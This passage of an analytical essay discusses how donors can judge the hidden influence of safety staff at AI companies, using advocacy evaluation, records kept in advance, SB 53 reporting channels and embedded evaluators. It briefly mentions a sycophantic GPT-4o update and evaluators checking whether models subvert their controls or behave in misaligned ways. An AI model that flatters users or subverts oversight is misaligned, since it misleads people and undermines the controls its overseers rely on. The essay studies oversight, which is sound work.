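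| Squeezed testing and the fallback plan | Spring 2024 | July 2024 | Employees, then reporters |
| Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | May 2025 | OpenAI |
| Pause in use of the long-horizon model | Not disclosed | July 2026 | OpenAI |

Any of these records can overturn a belief about a single event. Before 20 July 2026, a well-informed outsider might have been confident that OpenAI had never stopped its own staff from using a model because of how it behaved. Once OpenAI reported such a pause on that date, the outsider should have dropped the belief almost entirely, since OpenAI would have been foolish to invent something that hundreds of employees could deny. But beliefs about how much influence safety staff usually have should change much less, because of how these examples reach the public.

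Suppose safety staff have 40 serious disagreements with their executives in a year. An outsider thinks the staff are equally likely to be strong and lose 10 of them, or weak and lose 30. Each defeat has a 10 percent chance of reaching a reporter, independently of the others. The chance that at least one defeat leaks is then 65 percent if the staff are strong and 96 percent if they are weak. Learning that at least one has leaked should therefore raise the outsider's estimate of the probability that the staff are weak from 50 percent to only about 60 percent. A vivid story about a launch party will probably change most readers' estimates by much more.

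If nothing leaked all year, the probability that the staff are weak would fall to 11 percent. The size of that drop depends on the outsider being right about how often defeats leak. At a company so secretive that a defeat has a 1 percent chance of leaking, a year without leaks would lower the probability only to 45 percent. Someone who compares two companies by their number of leaks may therefore be measuring which has stricter confidentiality agreements.

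Company accounts need a similar discount, because a company can choose which pauses to describe. One that describes three successful pauses may have had three requests to pause or 30. Its admissions of failure deserve more trust, but they aren't a representative sample either. OpenAI explained the sycophantic update after millions of people could see that something was wrong with it. If few users had noticed the failure, OpenAI probably wouldn't have published a post-mortem, even if its testers' doubts had been just as sound.

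Court files can justify the largest revisions because they sometimes include private messages written before the outcome. In the fictional case of the delayed launch, the evidence had raised the probability that the researcher's memo played a part from 0.2 to 0.83. Imagine that a lawsuit later turns up an email of 2 February, the day before she sent the memo, in which the head of product tells a colleague that the launch will slip to April. Such an email might have a probability of 20 percent if the memo played no part and 1 percent if it did, allowing for the chance that he later changed his mind and the memo changed it back. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05, and the probability that the memo played a part falls back to about 0.2. An email of the same date insisting on a 1 March launch would raise that probability. But neither email would come out unless somebody sued the company over something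 to which the launch date was relevant.

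## How funders evaluate advocacy they cannot observe

A donor deciding on next year's grants cannot wait for a lawsuit. Foundations faced this problem long before AI, because they fund campaigns and litigation and can rarely tell whether a law passed because of them. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that the methods used to evaluate clinics and job training are of little help with advocacy, and that funders should rely on trained judgement instead.

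### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt compared two American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a limit on carbon emissions. Both had ample money, years of preparation and allies in business. In 2010 Congress passed health care reform, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. Copying the winners is also risky because opponents adapt and a tactic can stop working once everyone uses it, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls.

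Early wins can mislead a funder too, because politicians who pass a small reform may feel they have dealt with the problem. An executive who agrees to one extra safety test might feel the same way.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advised funders to spread their grants across many different approaches and to judge them all together, over the longest period possible. They also suggested evaluating organisations on their ability to spot opportunities and adapt, and giving less weight to any single victory. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together accounts from people she has learned to trust or discount.

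The two men looked back on the essay in 2023, in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Teles compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Advocates have to prepare in advance, but chance mostly decides when their opportunity comes. He said people almost always read too much into political success. In the fictional case of the delayed launch, the January incident created the opportunity. A donor who had paid for the researcher's training could reasonably value her having a proposal ready, even though the same proposal might have failed in a quieter year.

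Judging many grants together reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't reveal hidden results. Suppose a donor makes 20 grants and thinks it equally likely that they all have a 10 percent chance of major success or that they all have a 2 percent chance. If none succeeds, the probability that the higher figure is right falls from 50 percent to about 15 percent. But if outsiders can see only one success in five, seeing none lowers it only to 42 percent. A donor to quiet work would need to make many more grants, or wait much longer, to learn the same amount.

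Professional evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that Teles and Schmitt's essay undersold their methods. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute conceded that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who made a change happen, but said they can help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Teles and Schmitt answered that one popular planning tool listed 43 activities, outcomes and impacts, so evaluators still had to use their judgement to choose among them.

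Even so, a fixed method can stop her from changing the standard once she knows the result. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, describe a scorecard for politicians that gives one point for attending an event on an issue and up to five for actions such as pressing officials to change policy. A safety team could score its executives similarly, with one point for attending a briefing and five for moving a launch date. Someone has to choose the point values, but can do so before the year begins.

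*Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) reported that only 25 percent of 211 organisations surveyed had ever evaluated their advocacy. Three methods that evaluators have since used widely show what a donor to safety work could hope to learn.

### Bellwether interviews

Bellwethers are influential people, such as senior officials, journalists and business leaders, whose jobs require them to follow many issues. An evaluator interviews them to find out whether an issue has risen on decision makers' agendas. She invites the interviewees, some of whom have no special connection to the issue, to a general conversation without telling them whose work is under review. She first asks what they expect decision makers to act on, then raises the issue and asks what they have heard about it and from whom. She later repeats the interviews and compares the answers.

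Suppose a donor wants to know whether a researcher has made her company take network-intrusion tests seriously. In January and again in December, an evaluator asks 12 managers in product, security and finance what might hold up the next launch. Two mention intrusion tests in January, and eight do in December. The managers had no reason to flatter the researcher, because nobody had mentioned her. But an incident could have raised their concern without her help. The evaluator could check this by asking about another risk that the incident exposed but the researcher did not work on. If concern about both risks rose equally, she probably added little.

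The most useful interviews would be with the managers, but confidentiality rules them out because the managers would have to discuss unreleased products with an outsider. The evaluator could talk to regulators, journalists and former staff instead, but much of what they know about the company is public or out of date. The field is also so small that a manager who hears from an AI safety funder's evaluator may guess whose work is under review. The company could conduct the interviews and pass on only the totals, but the funder would then have to trust the company.

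### Outcome harvesting

Outcome harvesting works backwards from changes that have already happened. The evaluator agrees with the donor on what they need to know, then collects possible outcomes from documents and interviews. For each, she writes a short description of who changed what, when, and how the grantee contributed. She and the grantee revise the descriptions until they are specific enough to check. She then substantiates the claims by checking them with informed people who have no stake in them. Finally, she analyses the outcomes and helps the donor use the results.

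The description of the delayed launch might read: "On 12 February, the head of product moved the launch from 1 March to 12 April to allow more security tests. The researcher's memo of 3 February had proposed the tests and supplied the argument the head of product used." A finance manager who attended the meeting could confirm the first sentence and dispute the second. Asking him to check these claims is much more useful than asking him whether the researcher is influential.

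An outcome harvest can easily become a list of successes, because a request that changed nothing leaves no outcome to collect. The shareholder-engagement logs did not have this problem because they included every request.

Confidentiality damages the substantiation step most. Suppose the researcher reports ten changes, her employer allows her to discuss only four, and independent colleagues confirm those four. The donor still knows little about the other six, because the four are probably the least sensitive, such as edits to a published policy. The six could include her greatest achievement and her worst exaggeration. The donor will also struggle to find someone inside the company who knows what happened and has no stake in it. Her teammates share the credit, and the head of product may prefer to think he decided on his own.

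### Contribution analysis

The evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis to judge whether a piece of work was one of the causes of a result. An evaluator using this method first writes down the result and its other possible causes. She then sets out the steps by which the work should have led to the result and the assumptions behind each step. She gathers the existing evidence, writes an account of the contribution, and looks for its weakest links. Then she collects more evidence about those links and revises the account. The claim that the work contributed is credible if the grantee did the work, the expected steps followed, and other causes don't fully explain the result.

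In the fictional case, process tracing covers the links from the memo to the launch review's decision. Contribution analysis would also examine whether the company runs the tests and whether engineers fix the faults the tests reveal. These later steps show whether the memo achieved anything beyond a delay, since the company could run the tests and still launch the model with the faults in it.

Devlin-Foltz and Fagen recommend asking whether a group contributed to a change instead of trying to attribute the change to one group, partly because a coalition whose members compete for sole credit may fall apart. This is good advice for a safety team, but a donor comparing two grants needs to know how large each contribution was, because a staff member who "contributed" to a delay could have added one day or six weeks.

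A donor outside the company may be able to confirm only that the researcher sent a memo and that the launch was late. The steps in between are confidential, and a good writer can make almost any two events sound connected. The evaluator should therefore mark each step as checked, reported by the grantee, or unknown. If she has checked none of the middle steps, the account is still only a hypothesis.

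### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

One funder has also tried to gain quiet influence at an AI company directly. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the foundation recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board and, with another director, oversee its work on safety and governance. The foundation expected this partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

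Open Philanthropy also wrote down how it would judge the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or changed its own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and whether the two still agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years. The questions were sensible, but Open Philanthropy did not say which concrete differences it expected, so readers could not tell what would count as failure.

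In January 2023 Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that much of the grant's purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that doing so had brought benefits. He did not name any decision he had changed. His overall verdict is garbled in the published transcript, but it seems to have been favourable.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook cofounder whose fortune paid for most of the foundation's grants, was not sure what he could legally share. He said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence". Another participant in the same online discussion remembered a foundation staff member saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. Readers cannot check this second-hand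 account.

The grant may also have done harm by helping OpenAI build powerful AI sooner. Moskovitz thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company earlier than it did in 2019. He even hoped the grant had slowed things down. A critic replied that more money lets a laboratory run more experiments, any of which might produce a breakthrough.

The foundation's approval may have mattered more than its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement. One defender of the grant thought it was quite likely the foundation's best, but said its main possible downside was that it might have encouraged safety-minded people to work at OpenAI. He guessed that such people had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by between six months and three years, though he did not think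 most of them were there because of the grant. If these guesses are roughly right, a small effect on recruitment could outweigh the effect of everything Karnofsky said in board meetings.

The answer also depends on when one asks. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest over his wife's role at Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, was on the board when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The next day, one observer wrote that having safety-minded people with influence over OpenAI still seemed a good bet "as of 5:36pm PST". Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

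The board's minutes could show what Karnofsky argued for and how the directors voted, but not what OpenAI would have done with someone else in his seat or whether its researchers would have taken up the same safety problems anyway.

### Pledges that anyone can count

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky described a grant that was much easier to evaluate. Open Philanthropy paid for campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly, especially once their competitors had. When companies broke their pledges, the campaigners protested again. Karnofsky estimated that companies had kept about half of the pledges, maybe more, and said this was probably the foundation's most successful programme.

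He was judging his own foundation's work, but other people can check it. Anyone can list the companies that made a pledge, note the deadlines and find out which eggs they buy. A funder who counted only pledges would have overstated the campaign's success by a factor of about two, but could use the public record to correct the mistake. Even for eggs, it's uncertain how much the campaign changed, since some companies might have switched anyway because of new laws or their customers' tastes. When an executive privately promises a safety team more tests, the donor can't see whether he keeps his word.

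Donors could try to make safety work easier to check by favouring people who persuade companies to make public commitments. Karnofsky recommends a similar approach to AI. He says the egg campaigns worked only because the changes were cheap for the companies and the benefit to animals was more than trivial. A promise to publish test results might be cheap enough, but a promise to stop training a dangerous model probably would not be. Anthropic has already dropped one commitment of that second kind. A donor who paid only for public pledges would also have no reason to support someone who quietly persuades an engineer to fix a flaw.

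### The funder's own interests

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were also its technical advisers. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the foundation's account of the grant before publication. The disclosures give readers reason to be careful, but readers cannot tell from them how far these relationships affected the decision.

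Friendships can also give a funder better information. Teles and Schmitt point out that advocates may admit their difficulties only to people they trust deeply, and that hired consultants rarely have such relationships. The friend most likely to hear that a project is failing may therefore also be the person least willing to end it. A foundation could let that person gather the information and have someone else decide whether to renew the grant.

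Financial interests are harder to separate. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to The Next Web. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, published in September 2026 before Anthropic listed its shares, Smith (2026) called the foundation a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to be one of the two main channels for the new fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But a foundation that hopes to receive money from a company's staff has a reason to avoid concluding that the company's safety work achieves little, even if nobody there asks for a favour.

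Funders also judge their own past decisions. Schmitt told Firetail that much evaluation is "just self-justification". Berger told Smith that the foundation's early bets on AI safety had "aged really well". OpenAI brought in one of those bets, Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face breach. The foundation had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. OpenAI's choice is good evidence that Redwood had become useful, and Devlin-Foltz and Fagen likewise suggest counting how often policymakers seek an advocate's advice. But we learn little about the grants that led nowhere from an example that a funder picks afterwards, and a funder that makes many unlikely bets should expect many such grants.

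A funder that publishes its reasoning will find it harder to forget what it expected. A critic quoted in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* complained that Coefficient Giving's staff no longer published their ideas as they once had. Berger does write an annual letter, but a letter about a whole foundation has little room to explain what went wrong with one grant.

### Does judging people reward reputation?

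Funders who judge the advocate instead of the result may pay whoever has the best reputation. Teles and Schmitt saw part of this danger, warning that rivals for the same money may judge each other too harshly, that friends may be too generous, and that all advocates have reasons to exaggerate their own importance. They still thought people who work on the same issue usually know who does good work and whom policymakers take seriously. They based this view on long experience of think tanks and campaigns, where much of the work is public.

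Peers probably know less about safety staff than about ordinary campaigners. A researcher at another company cannot read a safety employee's internal memos or attend launch reviews, so his high opinion of her may rest on what she told him. People who talk about their successes also gain better reputations than those who let an executive think the idea was his own. The objection is therefore more serious for quiet influence.

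Judging results would not avoid the problem, because a donor who can't see them has to learn about them from the same people. It would also reward luck. A better approach is to look for signs of skill that don't depend on reputation. Teles and Schmitt praised conservative foundations whose staff spent much of their time reading their grantees' work. A donor can't read a confidential memo, but could ask the researcher to write one about a fictional launch. The donor could then remove her name and ask former executives whether the memo would have changed their minds.

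Funders can also ask references for specific examples. A colleague asked whether the researcher is influential may just repeat her reputation, so it is more useful to ask what he last did differently because of her. If he can't remember anything, that is informative too. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company, might be able to answer from direct observation.

A written exercise would undervalue someone whose main skill is knowing when to talk to the head of product alone, and it would be a poor test of whether she keeps pressing after a refusal. Donors can judge a training programme with 200 graduates more reliably than they can judge any one graduate, because the programme's record depends less on one lucky memo or one friend's generous account.

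## Records that can be kept in advance without breaking confidence

A donor who asks a former colleague for an example of someone's influence gets only what that colleague happens to remember. Safety staff can make such questions easier to answer by keeping records before they know how a decision will turn out. One careful employee can keep some of these records alone, but others require the cooperation of the company, the state or outside evaluators.

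### A private log

The simplest record is a log that a researcher fills in on the day she makes each request. She writes down what she asked for, what she expects the company would have done without the request, the probability that it will agree, a date for checking, and what will count as failure. One entry might read: "I asked for an outside team to attack the model before launch. Without my request, the company would probably have used only our own testers. I think the chance of success is 40 percent. I will check on 30 June. If no contract has been signed by then, the request has failed, even if everyone has agreed in principle." Defining failure in advance stops her from counting a promise as a success.

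A safety employee who logs her forecasts has to follow her employer's rules. OpenAI (2026) lists using the company's information "for personal purposes" as a form of theft. A log that names unreleased models could therefore get her into trouble if she keeps it to impress a donor, even if it stays on a company laptop. She should ask permission first. A company would have less reason to object to a version with only entry numbers, probabilities, dates and results, which is enough to check her forecasts.

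The table shows a year of invented entries.

| Request | Forecast if she asks | Forecast if she says nothing | Adopted by the check date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line on the launch checklist | 90% | 20% | Yes |
| Extra intrusion test | 80% | 40% | Yes |
| Stricter default filter | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| Second reader for safety reports | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| Monitoring of one more training run | 60% | 20% | No |
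| Publication of a test result | 50% | 10% | No |
| Outside team to attack the model | 40% | 20% | Yes |
| More chips for safety tests | 30% | 10% | No |
| Two-week launch delay | 20% | 10% | No |
| Cancellation of a training run | 10% | 5% | No |
| **Expected or actual adoptions** | **5.2** | **2.15** | **5** |

Her success rate is 50 percent, and she expected 52. She also seems to know which requests are easy. For the five she thought most likely to succeed, her average forecast was 74 percent, and the company adopted four. For the other five, her average forecast was 30 percent, and the company adopted one. Forecasters use the term "calibration" for this match between stated probabilities and results. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps between forecast and result, so a lower score is better. Hers is 0.13, while someone who answered 50 percent every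 time would score 0.25.

However, ten entries can reveal only large errors. If her true success rate were 30 percent, she would have a 15 percent chance of winning five or more. To detect a smaller error, she would need several years of entries or a pooled log from several colleagues. Even a short log could help someone who badly underestimates how often people say yes, as the participants in Flynn and Lake's experiments did. If she had expected two or three adoptions and got five, she should probably ask for more.

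The log cannot establish that she caused any of the five changes. Her forecasts imply that the company would have made about two of the ten changes if she had stayed silent, so she might claim credit for roughly three. But she asked for all ten, so the log cannot show whether her forecasts of what would happen if she stayed silent were accurate.

She can test those forecasts indirectly by also logging the minor problems she doesn't raise. If she expects the company to fix two in ten of them on its own and it fixes six, she has probably been claiming too much credit for her requests.

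### Sealed predictions

The log's author may find it convincing, but a donor has to trust that she wrote each entry when she says she did. A sealed prediction removes that doubt. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which showed that he had the idea by then without revealing it to his rivals. He published the solution two years later.

The modern version uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. The researcher writes a sentence such as "By 30 June the company will publish intrusion-test results for every new model." She should add some random characters to it so that a colleague can't identify the sentence by running likely guesses through the function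 and looking for a match. She then runs the whole text through the function and posts the string somewhere that records the date. In July she publishes the text, including the random characters, and anyone can run it through the same function to confirm that it produces the same string.

Sealing a secret doesn't make it safe to publish later, so she should seal only statements she would be free to make openly. That rules out most of what she asks for in memos. Predictions about public events are safer, but at a listed company such as Anthropic, an insider's forecast of a launch date could affect the share price, and she would need the company's permission. A correct prediction also proves only that she expected the event, not that she caused it.

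The more serious weakness is that people may reveal only their hits. Someone could seal "the launch will slip" and "the launch will not slip" on the same day and later publish whichever came true. The remedy is to number the predictions, announce in advance when each will be opened, and count any that stay sealed. Suppose a researcher seals 12 predictions, then reveals five hits and two misses. Her success rate appears to be 71 percent, but it could be from 42 to 83 percent, depending on the five still sealed. Some may be sealed for good reasons, such as a project that became confidential, but a donor who cannot tell whether the reasons are good should use the lower figure.

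The software is free, so any employee could start today. There is no well-known case of safety staff at an AI company using it to document their influence.

### Anonymous staff surveys

Surveys could reach people interviewers tend to miss, such as those whose concerns led nowhere. Twice a year, a company could ask all its staff whether they had raised a safety concern, whether anyone with authority answered, whether the decision changed, and whether they had kept a concern to themselves. It could also ask managers whether a safety argument had changed any of their decisions. Some of the answers would have to be mistaken if, for example, 40 percent of the safety staff said they had changed a launch plan and hardly any product managers could remember such a change.

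Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a small team, where a job title and a starting year may identify a person. One solution is randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single "yes" proves anything about the person who gave it. If 65 percent of staff answer "yes" when asked whether they kept a concern to themselves, about 50 percent of staff did so because of the coin. The other 15 percent come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true figure is about 30 percent. This estimate is imprecise. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, and for a team of ten the result would be nearly worthless.

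No leading AI company appears to publish surveys of this kind. Even a good survey would measure what staff believe about their influence, and those beliefs would be subject to the biases that the experiments found. It would be most useful if repeated regularly, because a sudden rise in the number of people who keep quiet would be informative even if everyone misjudged their own influence.

### Internal channels under California law

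Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to keep one kind of record, through an anonymous channel for certain employees to report concerns inside the company. This is one of the act's strictest rules, which apply to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The channel must be open to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many safety researchers but not every engineer who notices something wrong.

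The employee must believe in good faith either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must then update the employee monthly on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

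For concerns that qualify, the law therefore creates dated evidence that the company's leaders were told. This is good evidence that staff were heard, the weakest of the three meanings of success. The law doesn't cover most quiet influence, because a request for a second reader or a stricter filter seldom involves a specific and substantial danger to the public.

Outsiders will see much less than directors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but they need not mention who had warned of the problem. Employees can also report concerns to the state attorney general, who must publish an annual summary of such reports, without names, starting in 2027. Neither duty gives the public the quarterly reports that directors receive.

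Outsiders can compare the promises in a company's published policy with the law. OpenAI promises people who report misconduct an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to tell them when its review has finished, and it does not regard that review as a formal investigation. SB 53's monthly updates would still apply to any concern that meets the legal test. The anonymous reporting line can't be credited to SB 53, because OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, well over a year before the law passed.

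AIWI reports that Anthropic has published a policy, narrower than OpenAI's, on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI also tried to influence OpenAI quietly. It assessed the company's 2024 policy and privately shared its findings, and OpenAI later published a better policy. To its credit, AIWI disclosed that OpenAI said the revision had begun before the assessment arrived. If AIWI had sealed its list of recommendations before sending them, readers could now check how many of the distinctive ones appear in the new policy.

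Anonymous reports are hard to use as evidence because nobody can later prove who wrote them. Someone filing a report could include the cryptographic hash of a sentence containing her name and some random characters. The hash would reveal nothing about her until she produced the sentence, which she could do if she wanted credit or needed to prove in court that she had warned the company.

### Embedded evaluators

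Embedded evaluators could in principle read the records that outsiders can't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their planned role as verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess whether its models and training processes are aligned. They would have desks, badges and direct access to employees, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports but not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

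Negotiations over the details were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which could make nervous researchers less willing to talk. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms.

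The first evaluator Anthropic named, Accenture's AI business Faculty, was new, and its access and reporting terms were still unsettled in October. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

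#### What they may see and publish

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The other two have published terms that show more clearly what might happen to evidence of quiet influence.

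Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

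Apollo also may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rule and concludes that the programme as a whole falls short of Altman's promise. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that she asked for better monitoring in May and her manager refused. Apollo could publish this if it found her dated request in the files. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited the conclusions. The rule is justified, since publishing only one side of the argument could be unfair to the manager. But it works much better for staff who kept a written record than for those who persuaded someone in an informal conversation.

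Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not "employee-like".

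#### Whether they have started, and whether they will study disagreement

By November, outside researchers had already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but on particular investigations. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for its report on the pace of development there, according to KTVU. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Transluce's new arrangement at OpenAI was due to begin in early December, and Apollo gave no starting date for its own.

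None of the four assessments explicitly covers internal disagreement. They concern models, tests and safeguards, and Amodei's description of the job also covers whether the company does what it says. An evaluator might still come across an argument between staff while checking a commitment. METR proposes interviewing employees when investigating incidents, which could reveal warnings the company ignored. This method is better at finding failures of influence than successes, because METR would have no incident to investigate if a warning had prevented it.

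A company could fill part of the gap by asking evaluators to check one more claim, such as "Before this launch, every written safety objection received a written answer." The evaluator could sample 20 objections and report how many got an answer and how many led to a change, without naming anyone. Outsiders would then have figures that came from neither the safety staff nor the executives, though the figures would not establish who deserved the credit.

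Records kept in advance would work only if staff were willing to put objections in writing and talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who only suspect that Balesni is right will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

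### What the records cost

Any of these records could end up in court, as Greg Brockman's journal did. A researcher's log would be a more obvious target because it lists warnings by date. She can't simply delete it when a lawsuit begins. At OpenAI, which California is now suing, it counts as misconduct to fail to keep records under a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve possible evidence.

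Disclosing these records in court may harm the company and perhaps the researcher, but not necessarily the public. If executives ignored ten clear warnings, a court ought to find out. But lawyers may respond by telling staff to put less in writing, and the company would then lose the warnings as well as the evidence. A researcher can reduce this risk by recording requests and results in neutral language and leaving out her opinion of the people who refused the requests.

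Colleagues may also talk less freely if a researcher keeps a log. An executive thinking aloud about whether to delay a launch won't want his first reaction recorded as a refusal. Quiet influence often depends on letting him change his mind without embarrassment, so the log should record only his final decision, and the researcher should not use it to remind him that she was right.

The worst effects would come from using the logs to decide promotions or grants. Colleagues who had been content to let an idea spread would have a reason to claim it, and two people who had shaped it together might each log it as their own success. Staff would also learn to choose easy requests. Someone who proposed ten new lines for the checklist, each with a 90 percent chance of being accepted, would average nine successes, while someone who made ten attempts to cancel a dangerous training run, each with a 10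 percent chance, would average one. A manager who compared their logs would wrongly promote the person who proposed the checklist lines.
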